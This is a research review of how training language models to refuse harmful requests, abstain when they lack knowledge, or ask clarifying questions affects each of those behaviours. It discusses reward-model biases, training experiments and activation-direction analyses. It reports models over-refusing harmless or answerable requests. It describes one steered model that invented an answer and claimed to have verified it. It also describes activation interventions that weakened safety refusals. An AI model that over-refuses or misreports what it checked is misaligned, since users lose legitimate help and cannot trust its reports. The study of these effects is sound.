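A reward model that ignored the prompt would learn only the overall rate at which annotators preferred the declining response, 76%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it would score that response ln(0.76/0.24) = 1.15 points higher in every pair. On harmful prompts it would agree with the annotators in 90% of pairs, the same as a reward model that had learned to tell the prompts apart, so a test on harmful prompts could not distinguish the two. On ambiguous prompts it would agree in only 20% of pairs, compared with 80% for the other model.

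The direction of the error depends on the ratio of harmful to ambiguous pairs. With 200 harmful pairs and 800 ambiguous ones, at the same rates, declining would win 34% of the time overall. The same crude reward model would then score compliance higher, even for requests to help with a crime.

Training does discourage this, because a reward model that takes account of the prompt can reduce the average loss per pair from 0.55 to 0.36 by giving declining a bonus of 2.2 on harmful prompts and a penalty of 1.4 on ambiguous ones. Yet it could still learn the wrong lesson from the 20%. Annotators in this example usually liked clarifying questions and almost never liked stock refusals. A reward model that treated both as "declining an ambiguous request" would score a good question below a guess. To catch this, the audit has to record what kind of non-compliance each response was.

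Deleting every pair that contains a refusal would leave only the 50 pairs with clarifying questions. It would remove the 720 pairs in which a safety refusal was rightly preferred and the 145 in which a stock refusal to an ambiguous prompt was rejected. Those 145 pairs teach a model not to give up on an unclear request, so a filter meant to reduce unhelpful refusals would remove the examples that best discourage them.

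### Auditing the reward model

A developer who uses someone else's reward model may not have its training data, but can still compare the scores it gives to different responses. The comparison should be between responses to the same prompt, because preference training determines only the differences between their scores.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on expressions of doubt by comparing direct answers with the same answers introduced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A good reward model should rank these answers as OpenAI does, with a direct wrong answer last.

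The reward models usually scored a direct wrong answer above the same wrong answer with a hedge. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a public ranking of reward models at the time, scored the hedged version of a wrong answer to school maths problems higher in only 0.7% of cases. Hedging a right answer also made the reward models less likely to score it above a direct wrong answer, by an average of 23 percentage points. Training a language model on such scores would teach it to sound confident whether or not it was right.

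Fein and colleagues largely removed this penalty without retraining. They averaged each reward model's internal activations separately for hedged and direct answers, took the difference, and removed the component along it before the model calculated its score. Each model's average penalty fell below 2 points, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%. They tested only hedged answers, so the result might differ for an outright "I don't know."

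The closest test for refusals comes from Movva and colleagues, who trained a reward model on Chatbot Arena votes. It chose the right response in 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety examples, compared with 25% for random choice. They then reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which a refusal most clearly lost to unsafe content. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other skills such as maths and following instructions. Those measures would not show whether the model had started rewarding refusals to vague or unanswerable questions, so a developer who relabels data this way should test for that too.

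Preference labels from language models need a similar check. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that model judges rated ethical refusals more favourably than users did, but found no such gap for technical refusals. Switching from human to AI labels could therefore raise the reward for objecting without changing the reward for admitting a limitation.

There is less evidence on clarifying questions. HH-RLHF annotators preferred direct advice, which suggests that some reward models will score clarifying questions too low, but this finding is about the preference data, not reward model scores. A developer could test a reward model with the example of a user who asks for a summary of a contract but forgets to attach it. Asking for the file should score higher than both "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" and an invented summary. When the contract is attached,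 an accurate summary should score highest. If asking for the file still scores highest, the reward model has learned to reward questions even when nothing is missing.

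## What training one kind of non-compliance does to the others

An audit can show that a dataset is skewed, but not how much the skew will change a model. To find that out, researchers train a model on one kind of non-compliance and then measure the others. Most of these experiments use open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading assistants. Most also use supervised fine-tuning on example responses instead of preference pairs. In these experiments, training on one kind of non-compliance usually interferes with the others, but the size and direction of the effect depend on what else is in the training data and sometimes on the order of training.

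### From one kind of uncertainty to the rest

Jain and colleagues taught Llama-3 8B to decline one type of question, those whose answers depend on today's date or on events after the model's training. They had a larger Llama model write about 2,000 such questions from newspaper articles, with short refusals that explained the problem. They mixed varying numbers of these refusals into Alpaca, a general instruction dataset with hardly any refusals, and trained the model on the result.

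They then tested it on two other groups of prompts. TriviaQA consists of general-knowledge questions that the model should try to answer. CoCoNot is a benchmark of requests that a model should not simply carry out, because they are incomplete, unanswerable, unsafe, beyond its abilities or addressed to it as if it were a person. The researchers left out CoCoNot's own time-related questions.

Training on time-related refusals raised the refusal rate from about 0% to 15% on TriviaQA questions and from about 40% to 50% on CoCoNot requests. As few as 200 of these refusals were enough to raise both rates.

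The TriviaQA result is over-abstention. The CoCoNot result looks like a benefit, since a model should decline those requests, but it doesn't show that the model became better at recognising them. The CoCoNot result also combines all the categories, so it is unclear whether safety refusals rose.

A uniform rise in the general tendency to decline, the *b* of the worked example, doesn't fit these numbers well. The rise from 1% to 15% on TriviaQA is an increase of about 2.9 in the log-odds, which would have taken CoCoNot refusals from 40% to over 90%. The training apparently spread most to prompts that resembled the training questions, which, like trivia questions, were short factual questions about people and events. If so, developers should look for interference first among the ordinary requests most similar to those they are teaching a model to decline.

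Jain and colleagues prevented the spread by adding one answerable question about a dated past event as a contrast example for every refusal. Both the over-abstention and the accidental gain on CoCoNot disappeared, so a developer who wants more refusals in CoCoNot's categories has to train for them.

To avoid reproducing newspaper text, the larger model that wrote the contrast examples was told to answer every question and to make up information if necessary. Some of the examples therefore taught the model being trained to answer with invented facts. Refusal rates don't show whether it then guessed more often. Anyone who copies the method should use answers they have checked.

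Adding a smaller number of contrast examples also helps, but less. In a separate experiment, Jain and colleagues trained the model on about 10,000 refusals from CoCoNot's training set, covering all its categories. The share of harmless contrast prompts that the model wrongly declined rose from 1% to 32%. Adding about 1,000 contrast examples brought this down to 18%.

The effect may be weaker in preference training. When Jain and colleagues added the time-related refusals during DPO, the model declined 22% of time-related questions, compared with 67% when they added them during supervised fine-tuning and 12% when they left them out. The comparison covers only questions they wanted the model to decline, so it doesn't show how far DPO spreads refusals to other prompts.

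Other researchers have seen the same kind of transfer as an advantage. *R-Tuning* (2023), which introduced an early method for teaching models to admit ignorance, describes the ability to refuse as a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks and improves with training on several of them. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), however, reports an experiment in which abstention did not transfer. Half of the training prompts included an instruction to answer "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed the instruction from the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero, because the model had learned to abstain only when told to. Training can easily tie abstention to an explicit instruction, which may limit interference but makes the abstention useless to anyone who leaves the instruction out.

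### "I don't know" training and over-abstention

In the standard method for teaching abstention, the developer asks the model every question in a training set. The developer then keeps the correct answers, replaces the wrong ones with "I don't know", and fine-tunes the model on the results.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this recipe and their refinement of it, CRaFT, in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA questions and tested it on other TriviaQA questions and on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries.

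| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TriviaQA: right | Wrong | Declined | Natural Questions: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67% | 33% | 0% | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Standard recipe | 45% | 13% | 41% | 17% | 26% | 57% |
| CRaFT | 44% | 11% | 46% | 19% | 28% | 54% |

On TriviaQA, the standard recipe removed about a third of the model's right answers and a larger share of its wrong ones. The share of its answers that were right therefore rose from 67% to 77%.

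After training, the model declined more than half of the questions in Natural Questions, but it still got only 40% of its answers right, the same as before. It had learned to decline more often without learning which of these questions it couldn't answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat did somewhat better, with its accuracy on the questions it answered rising from 29% to 37%.

Zhu and colleagues identify two causes. One is that very similar questions can get opposite labels because the model knows one answer and not the other. The other is that fine-tuning changes what the model knows, while the labels are based on what it knew at the start. In a trial run on multiple-choice questions, the model improved on 69% of the questions to which it had initially given the right answer a probability below 50%. Many "I don't know" labels would therefore have been out of date before training ended.

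CRaFT leaves out questions on which the model improves in a trial run, and takes its "I don't know" examples from those where the model is least certain. Zhu and colleagues present it as a fix for excessive refusal. On their combined score, which weighs right answers against wrong ones, it beat the standard recipe in all eight combinations of model and test, but it gave fewer right answers in seven of them. It mostly made abstention more selective rather than less frequent. The training mix may help explain this, since both methods used four "I don't know" examples for every ordinary answer.

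*DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark in which models can draw on retrieved documents as well as their own knowledge, found a similar drawback in the two Trust-Align models, which were fine-tuned to abstain. The smaller one, with 3 billion parameters, correctly abstained on 89% of unanswerable questions, up from 36% for the model it was built from. But it attempted only 44% of answerable questions, while every model outside the Trust-Align pair attempted at least 79%. The 395 answerable questions it declined were only slightly harder than average, as the other models got 66% of them right, compared with 69% of all answerable questions.

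However, teaching a model to abstain does not always make it over-abstain. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Averaged over four sets of questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's wrong answers fell from 53% to 21%, while its right answers fell only from 32% to 31%. *R-Tuning* cut the same model's right answers to 20% and left 34% wrong. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's right answers fell from 23% to 19% with *TruthRL*'s reward and to 10% with *R-Tuning*. When the models could consult retrieved documents, even *R-Tuning* reduced their right answers little or not at all.

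One likely reason is that reinforcement learning scores the model's current responses, so its signal doesn't go out of date as the labels in the standard recipe do. Some over-abstention remained. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the questions that TruthRL models declined. Averaged over three models and three datasets, the original models had answered about 84% of these questions wrongly and about 16% correctly. Retraining a TruthRL model with different rewards for abstaining barely changed the share of questions it answered, so a developer can't count on the reward to set the level of caution.

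Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, adjusted the reward for abstaining during training according to how consistently the model answered each question. They report better abstention than with a fixed three-level reward in five of six categories, though their method did better on only 17 of the 31 datasets. They also report no loss of the original model's accuracy.

### From factual accuracy to safety

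In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) argue that making a model more truthful can weaken its safety refusals. Their main evidence comes from changing a model's activations while it runs, not from training it to be truthful. They trained a very small add-on to Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions paired with wrong answers. The add-on gave them a direction in the model's activations that reduced truthfulness, so they pushed the activations the opposite way to increase it. They then measured accuracy on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and counted unsafe responses to harmful requests from AdvBench and StrongReject.

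| Strength of the push towards truthfulness | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Unsafe responses on AdvBench | Unsafe responses on StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

The loss of safety is severe, but nearly all of it comes with the stronger pushes, as does nearly all of the gain in accuracy. The paper doesn't compare these pushes with equally strong ones in a random direction, so part of the loss might come from disturbing the model rather than from anything related to truthfulness. However, two existing methods for improving truthfulness, which also alter activations, made the same model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

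Mahmoud and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmless commonsense questions. Ordinary fine-tuning raised unsafe responses from 0.8% to 9.2% on AdvBench and from 0.3% to 9.9% on StrongReject. Low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added parameters, raised them only to 2.9% and 1.0%. These results show that harmless training can make a model less safe. They don't show that greater truthfulness does, because neither method made the model more accurate on TruthfulQA.

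Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly changed. Its rate on AdvBench stayed at 0.2% after ordinary fine-tuning, and on StrongReject it went from 1.3% to 3.5%.

To prevent this, they used about 200 harmful prompts to find internal features linked to refusal, then removed the part of each training update that would alter those features. With this protection, the Llama model's unsafe responses fell to 0.6% on AdvBench and zero on StrongReject. Its average score on seven language tasks was 75.1%, compared with 76.4% for unprotected low-rank fine-tuning. The protection also largely held when they added harmful examples equal to 10% of the original data, with unsafe responses on AdvBench reaching 4%, compared with 55% for low-rank fine-tuning and 86% for ordinary fine-tuning.

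That result is good for a developer who wants to preserve existing refusals while training on something else. It doesn't help with over-refusal, because the method also preserves any mistaken refusals that the refusal features cause. Mahmoud and colleagues did not measure abstention or refusals of harmless requests.

### Training on knowledge, on safety and on both

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) come closest to fully testing interference between the two families in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, using CRaFT for knowledge and FalseReject for safety. FalseReject is a dataset meant to teach models to refuse dangerous requests while answering harmless ones that look dangerous. They tried each alone, one after the other in both orders, and both shuffled together.

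Each cell gives percentages for Llama, Qwen and Gemma, in that order. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The harmful requests come from AdvBench, and the harmless ones from XSTest, whose safe prompts resemble dangerous ones.

| Training | MMLU score | TriviaQA right | TriviaQA declined | Harmful declined | Harmless declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 / 69 / 71 | 63 / 45 / 68 | 17 / 25 / 12 | 21 / 12 / 57 | 26 / 35 / 83 |
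| Knowledge only | 66 / 71 / 65 | 52 / 44 / 53 | 40 / 45 / 37 | 31 / 24 / 70 | 60 / 55 / 69 |
| Safety only | 57 / 67 / 57 | 49 / 39 / 45 | 32 / 40 / 42 | 65 / 55 / 70 | 12 / 20 / 80 |
| Knowledge, then safety | 62 / 70 / 70 | 57 / 45 / 67 | 30 / 44 / 24 | 69 / 64 / 73 | 15 / 18 / 32 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 47 / 61 / 60 | 42 / 41 / 44 | 50 / 44 / 45 | 95 / 95 / 92 | 75 / 66 / 84 |
| Both shuffled together | 55 / 64 / 62 | 38 / 40 / 43 | 48 / 41 / 41 | 71 / 62 / 65 | 16 / 22 / 36 |

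Some of the starting values are odd. Son and colleagues found that the original Llama model refused only 21% of AdvBench requests, while Mahmoud and colleagues found that the same model responded unsafely to fewer than 1% of them. A response can be harmless without being a refusal, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. The table also gives only one figure for each setting, with no error range. Changes that appear in all three models are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute values.

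Training the three models to say "I don't know" made them all refuse 10 to 13 percentage points more of the harmful AdvBench requests, though none of that training concerned harm. Llama and Qwen also refused many more harmless requests. Gemma, which had refused most of them before the training, refused fewer. On XSTest's unsafe prompts, refusals fell from 100% to 97% in Llama and from 99% to 94.5% in Qwen, but rose from 78% to 100% in Gemma.

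This is mostly the opposite of the trade-off that Mahmoud and colleagues describe, but the two results are compatible. Mahmoud and colleagues pushed a model towards giving true answers, while Son and colleagues trained models to give fewer answers. "Improving honesty" can mean either, and the effect on safety may depend on which one a developer chooses.

Safety training made all three models decline trivia questions more often. The rate rose by about 15 points for Llama and Qwen and 30 for Gemma. It also rose for all three on Natural Questions, by 13 to 27 points.

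Nearly all of Llama's extra caution on TriviaQA was misplaced. Its right answers fell by 14.6 points and its wrong answers by only 0.6. Gemma's right answers fell by 22.7 points and its wrong answers by 7.0, about what declining at random would produce. Qwen was more selective, with right answers falling by 5.8 points and wrong answers by 9.7. These are net changes, and training may also have turned some right answers into wrong ones.

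FalseReject's harmless examples roughly halved Llama's and Qwen's refusals of harmless XSTest prompts, as intended, but both models still declined more trivia questions. Contrast examples of harmless requests apparently don't help a model recognize what it knows.

*The Alignment Veto* (2025), which asked models about the cultures of 16 countries, also suggests that models withhold answers they have. Instruction-tuned models refused 24% of sensitive questions and 12% of benign ones, sometimes when their internal predictions matched the human data. In two families of open models, the gap between sensitive and benign questions grew at each stage of training, from supervised fine-tuning through DPO to reinforcement learning. Each stage changes both the data and the algorithm, so this doesn't isolate the effect of safety examples. The gap did not vary reliably with model size, which is some reason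 to expect similar effects in larger models.

Son and colleagues counted only refusals to factual questions. Their results don't show whether safety training makes a model less likely to ask for a missing file, or more likely to deny that it can read one. Itai and colleagues provide the closest evidence on unclear requests. They found effects between ambiguity, missing knowledge and safety, but by altering activations, not by training.

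Knowledge training followed by safety training gave the best overall results in all three models. The models kept most of their right answers and general ability, and refused far fewer harmless requests than they had originally. The reverse order did much more damage. Llama's MMLU score fell from 63% to 47%, and its score on school maths problems from 66% to 35%. It refused three quarters of harmless XSTest prompts. On Natural Questions, it declined 82% of the questions and got 9% right, down from 27%.

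Son and colleagues suggest that safety training first suppresses responses in general, and that knowledge training can then make the refusals more selective. A simpler explanation is that the last stage has the strongest effect. Training on FalseReject makes models more willing to answer harmless requests, and later "I don't know" training could undo that. This fits the results for Llama and Qwen, which had low refusal rates on harmless prompts whenever safety training came last and high rates whenever knowledge training did.

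The earlier stage of training also affected the results. Knowledge training followed by safety training produced more right answers than safety training alone in all three models, with a difference of 22 points in Gemma. If only the last stage mattered, the two should have produced about the same number. Later knowledge training didn't erase the safety training either. In Llama, it raised refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 95%, which is consistent with a growing general habit of declining.

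The shuffled run suggests that mixing the data doesn't protect every behaviour. It kept refusals of harmless prompts fairly low, but gave 5 to 25 points fewer right answers on TriviaQA than knowledge training followed by safety training. Shuffling ensures that a model sees every kind of example throughout training, but not that there are enough of each, and a mix with too many "I don't know" examples will cause over-abstention in any order. Until someone also varies the proportions, developers have some reason to put knowledge training first, but not enough to treat this as a general rule.

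### Same data, different signal

Most of these experiments changed the training examples. They show that training on one behaviour can alter another, but not that using one signal for both caused the change. A model with separate labels and rewards for abstention and safety refusals, but no contrast examples, might have changed just as much. Son and colleagues' last three versions used the same data and differed only in when the model saw it.

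Jain and colleagues varied only the label. They trained on the same CoCoNot examples with no marker in front of refusals, one shared marker, or a separate marker for each category. The model refused about 99% of unsafe requests in every version. It wrongly declined 18% of contrast prompts with no marker, 13% with a shared marker and 12% with separate markers. Having a marker helped, but separating the categories added little under normal use. Because the responses themselves were identical, the experiment does not test the effect of shared wording or a shared reward.

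Wei and colleagues varied only the reward. Wrong answers always scored −1, while abstentions scored −1 in one version and 0 in the other. Their algorithm generates several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When abstentions scored −1, they could never score above that average, and they fell below it whenever another response in the group was right, so the model soon almost stopped abstaining. By the end of training with this reward, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 37% of questions right and 63% wrong. When abstentions scored 0, it got 31% right and 21% wrong, and declined the rest.

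A shared reward can therefore eliminate a useful behaviour even when the data stay the same. But the reward in this experiment grouped abstentions with errors, whereas a shared refusal reward would group them with safety refusals and score both highly. The experiment doesn't show whether a shared refusal reward would make a model decline questions it could answer. Testing that would require comparing shared and separate rewards for abstentions and safety refusals on the same prompts.

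## What model internals show about shared and separate mechanisms

Training experiments show that teaching a model to decline for one reason can change how often it declines for others, but they don't show why. One explanation is that the network uses some of the same internal mechanisms for both. Researchers test this by comparing a model's activations on prompts it should decline for different reasons. Their results seem to conflict. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, one team measured the overlap between knowledge abstention and safety refusal at 0.79 in a Llama model, while another researcher measured it at 0.05 in that model's close successor.

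### Directions and angles

Each layer of a language model produces a list of a few thousand numbers for every token. If the list had only two numbers, we could plot each prompt as a point on a page. Suppose harmless requests average (1, 2) and harmful ones average (4, 3). The refusal direction is the harmful average minus the harmless one, which is (3, 1). Suppose also that answerable questions average (1, 2) and unanswerable ones average (4, 1). The abstention direction, calculated the same way, is (3, −1).

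Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, whatever their lengths. For directions **a** and **b** it is

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|),

where **a** · **b** multiplies the directions number by number and adds up the results, and |**a**| is the length of **a**. The cosine is 1 for directions that agree exactly, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In the example it is (3 × 3 − 1 × 1) / (√10 × √10) = 0.8. The two directions share a large step to the right, which might represent declining in general. They differ in the vertical step, which might represent the reason.

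In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. In a model with 2,560 dimensions per layer, Itai and colleagues found that random directions had cosines of about 0 ± 0.02 with the directions they studied. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore small but probably not due to chance.

Activations can differ along a direction without the model using that difference. To test whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers strengthen or weaken it while the model runs and check whether refusals become more or less common. They also train probes, which are simple classifiers that try to distinguish two kinds of prompt using only the activations.

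### Evidence for a shared mechanism

Son and colleagues built 213 matched sets of four prompts with nearly the same wording. Each set has a question that the model can't answer, one that it shouldn't answer, and an answerable control for each. In the example they gave to the model that wrote the controls, all four prompts were requests for a phone number. The model can't give the number of a character in a novel and shouldn't give that of a named resident of the user's apartment building. The respective controls were the numbers of the Library of Congress and the building's management office. They kept only the sets in which all six of their models declined both problem questions and answered both controls. The six were the original Llama, Qwen and Gemma models from their training experiments, plus a version of each trained on knowledge and then on safety.

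At the layer where the knowledge and safety directions agreed most, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models. Two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, gave 0.78 and 0.72. The paper also reports that each direction scores 0.92 to 0.95 when projected onto the line midway between them. These scores follow from the cosine, so they aren't separate evidence. In the two-dimensional example, a cosine of 0.8 gives a score of 3/√10 = 0.95, and even directions at right angles would score 0.71.

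The probe results were less symmetrical. A probe trained to separate the safety questions from their controls also separated the knowledge questions from theirs with 80 to 86% accuracy, about as well as it did on the safety questions. A probe trained on the knowledge questions was 95 to 96% accurate on those but only 58 to 63% accurate on the safety questions, where chance is 50%. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusal relies more on the shared component, while knowledge abstention relies more on a component specific to it.

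Son and colleagues also looked at which words the directions make more likely. The shared component makes "sorry" and "regret" more likely than "yes" and "sure". The difference between the directions separates "presently" on the knowledge side from "illegal" and "privacy" on the safety side. This difference becomes pronounced only in the last few layers. They therefore describe refusal as a shared commitment to decline, followed by a specific reason.

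A network can hardly commit to declining a question before it detects a problem with it, even though refusals read as if the decision came before the reason. The gap between the two probes already appears in early layers, so the network may detect the reason early and only form its wording late.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, covered more kinds of non-compliance. They computed 11 directions from four datasets, including separate ones for hate speech, incomplete requests, questions with no determinate answer and requests beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions were only partly aligned, with typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, yet strengthening any of them raised both correct and mistaken refusals. At the highest strength tested, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at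 least 93% of those it should answer. The safety directions needed less strengthening than the others to reach those rates.

The choice of direction had more effect on the reason the model gave for refusing. When the researchers strengthened the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, Gemma cited its own limitations in all of its refusals of harmful prompts. When they strengthened the direction for incomplete requests, it said that the request was unclear in 76% of them. The effect was weaker and less consistent in the Llama and Qwen models. In one example, Gemma at first refused a question about human taxidermy on legal and ethical grounds. After an intervention that favoured capability statements, it still refused, but on the grounds that an AI can't perform actions in the real world, so a count of refusals would not show the change.

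Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to break the activations into features. For each category they listed the 1,000 features that best distinguished refused prompts from answered ones, and nearly 900 features appeared in all 11 lists. Lists that long include features that barely distinguish the prompts, and the interventions used only the top ten, so the overlap may exaggerate how much the categories share. But some features seem to serve both families. A language model labelled one of them "Commissioned public-harm communications" when given examples from all the datasets, and "Unsupported modality request" when given only requests about capabilities. Training that strengthened such a feature to prevent harm could also affect how the model responds to a request for a drawing.

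### Evidence for separation

Aaliyan, in *Two Refusals or One?*, compared safety refusal with abstention from lack of knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The cosine similarity between the directions for the two behaviors averaged 0.049 across the layers and never exceeded 0.183. Weakening the safety direction cut safety refusals from 98% to 16%, while abstention rose from 82% to 88%, a change that could be due to chance. Abstention in this model evidently did not depend on the safety direction.

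The reverse test was less informative because weakening the abstention direction had little effect. A probe could still identify the relevant prompts perfectly, so the model clearly represents the difference between questions it can and can't answer, but this one direction does little to control whether it abstains.

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, found a similar gap between recognition and behaviour. They studied questions that have no valid answer but that models often answer anyway, such as the cotangent of −540°. They wrote matched pairs of possible and impossible maths and code questions and tested 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Before a model wrote anything, a single direction in its activations separated the two kinds of question with an average score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The cosine between this recognition direction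 and the safety refusal direction averaged 0.087.

They then compared the impossible questions where a model pointed out the problem with those it answered anyway. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.40 with the recognition direction and 0.08 with the safety refusal direction. Strengthening the recognition direction made models treat more questions as invalid. In 10 of the 24 combinations they tested, the effect was at least 30 percentage points larger than that of a random direction.

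Du and Hu conclude that the models detect impossible questions but often answer them anyway, and that safety refusal does not use this detection. If so, training a model to refuse harmful requests more often would do little to stop it from inventing a value for an undefined cotangent. To prevent that, a developer would have to train it on impossible questions.

### Ambiguity, knowledge and safety in one model

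Itai and colleagues made matched pairs of requests for three reasons to decline, including ambiguity, which most of this research leaves out. A question about the release of "the 2006 film *Casino Royale*" becomes ambiguous without the year, because more than one film has that title. A question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* becomes unanswerable when an invented title replaces the real one. A request for a lock-picking tutorial becomes harmless when it asks for a weekly meal plan instead.

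In Qwen3-4B, the directions for the three reasons to decline had low cosine similarity: 0.19 between knowledge and safety, 0.16 between ambiguity and knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and safety. Even so, changing the strength of either the knowledge or the safety direction altered how often the model declined for the other two reasons. Changing the ambiguity direction altered how often it declined for knowledge reasons but not for safety reasons.

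Such side effects can occur even when the cosine is small. If two directions have a cosine of 0.19, a push of ten units along one is also a push of 1.9 units along the other, which may be enough to change some responses. This overlap doesn't explain why the effects were asymmetrical, since the cosine is the same whichever direction is pushed. It may take a smaller push to change the model's response to an ambiguous question than to a harmful one.

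One side effect was a fabricated answer. The researchers asked who plays Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*. The name is fictional and comes from an existing dataset of questions about an invented world. The model could not recall her and expressed uncertainty. After the researchers weakened the safety direction, it named a fictional actress and claimed to have verified the answer. This single example doesn't show how often the problem occurs, but it resembles the side effect in the worked example, where reducing over-refusal also reduced abstention.

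In another example, the researchers asked the model when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance. The model confidently gave an incorrect account of a bill from 1940. When they strengthened the ambiguity direction, the model asked which bill the user meant. Strengthening a direction in the activations can therefore prompt a clarifying question, and in this model that direction had little in common with safety refusal.

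Joad and colleagues' results suggest more overlap. Gemma originally declined all the incomplete requests they tested, but only 34% of them after they weakened a safety direction. It still declined 45% of the requests in each of the other three non-safety categories. In another test with different prompts, about three quarters of its non-safety refusals remained after a similar intervention, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Their classifier also sometimes counts clarifying questions as refusals, so some of the refusals that disappeared may have been useful questions.

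### Why the figures disagree

| Study | What it compares with safety refusal | Prompts | Where it measures the overlap | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Missing knowledge | Same wording for both reasons | Layer of greatest agreement, six models | 0.70–0.79 |
| Joad and colleagues | Incomplete requests | Safety prompts from the same dataset | One layer of Gemma | 0.55 |
| Joad and colleagues | Incomplete requests | Safety prompts from another dataset | One layer of Gemma | 0.13 |
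| Itai and colleagues | Missing knowledge | Matched separately for each reason | Two nearby layers of Qwen | 0.19 |
| Aaliyan | Missing knowledge | Contrasting pairs | Average over the layers of Llama | 0.05 |
| Du and Hu | Recognition of impossible questions | Matched for impossibility only | Activations without their main common variation, 11 models | 0.09 |
| Du and Hu | Recognition of impossible questions | Matched for impossibility only | Full activations, 11 models | 0.24 |

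Differences between models can't explain most of this variation. For Gemma-2-9B alone, Son and colleagues report 0.71 and Aaliyan reports 0.12. Joad and colleagues report figures for the same model including 0.31 and 0.72 between safety and questions with no determinate answer, depending on which safety prompts they used.

The choice of layer doesn't explain the difference either. Son and colleagues report the highest cosine of any layer, while Aaliyan reports an average, which would be lower. But even Aaliyan's highest figure for Llama is 0.183.

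The source of the prompts matters much more. Joad and colleagues computed one safety direction from CoCoNot, the benchmark that also supplied their incomplete requests, and another from WildGuardMix. The CoCoNot direction had a cosine of 0.55 with the direction for incomplete requests, while the WildGuardMix direction had a cosine of 0.13. The two safety directions had a cosine of 0.66 with each other, which is lower than Son and colleagues' figures for two different reasons to decline. Sampling error does not explain this, because directions from different samples of the same category had cosines of about 0.95 or more. A refusal direction evidently reflects the dataset a good deal, as well as the refusal.

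Matching the prompts reduces this problem but introduces another, because the direction also captures whatever the researchers changed to make a prompt answerable. Son and colleagues usually changed the target of the question in both the knowledge and safety prompts. Itai and colleagues changed a name in the knowledge questions and an action and its object in the safety requests. Using the same kind of change in both sets probably raises the cosine, while using different kinds probably lowers it. The real overlap could easily lie between 0.19 and 0.70.

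Du and Hu's two figures differ because they come from different parts of the activations. For the lower one, they removed the 100 main patterns of variation among answerable questions, which they interpret as topic, format and sentence structure. Those patterns accounted for about 81% of the overlap in the full activations. The lower figure is the better estimate if the patterns have nothing to do with declining. But some answerable questions bring a model closer to declining than others do, so removing the patterns may also have removed part of a real shared tendency to decline.

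Du and Hu also measured something different from Son and colleagues, who kept only questions that their models declined. Son and colleagues' directions therefore include whatever prepares a model to decline. Du and Hu's models almost never plainly refused an impossible question, so their recognition direction probably contains little of that preparation. A network could detect harm and impossibility separately but use the same mechanism to decline both. A low cosine for recognition and a high one for refusal would then both be correct.

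### Whether sensitive topics inflate the overlap

Son and colleagues chose 20 topics where refusals are common, including personal data, forged documents, fraud and cybersecurity. Their knowledge and safety questions both cover these topics, so even the unanswerable knowledge questions are about sensitive matters. This keeps the two sets comparable, but it might also make abstention and safety refusal look more alike than they ordinarily are.

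In the phone number example, both controls replace a person with an institution, so subtracting the control leaves a trace of "asks for a person's number" in both the knowledge direction and the safety direction, along with any shared tendency to decline. Suppose this trace accounts for two of the three steps to the right in the two-dimensional example. Without it, the directions would be (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine would fall from 0.8 to 0.

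The same trace could explain why the safety probe transferred better. A probe that had learned to detect requests for people's private details would work on both kinds of question, while one that had learned to detect invented names would work only on the knowledge questions.

Son and colleagues tested whether shared wording explained their result. The activations for the two controls were even more alike than those for the two problem questions, which rules out the shared template as the cause. But this comparison doesn't involve the step from a problem question to its control, where the trace would arise. They also repeated the analysis in Qwen3.5-9B with 125 matched examples derived from XSTest, and the cosine only fell from 0.78 to 0.76. Even XSTest's safe prompts sound dangerous, so the sensitive topics remained.

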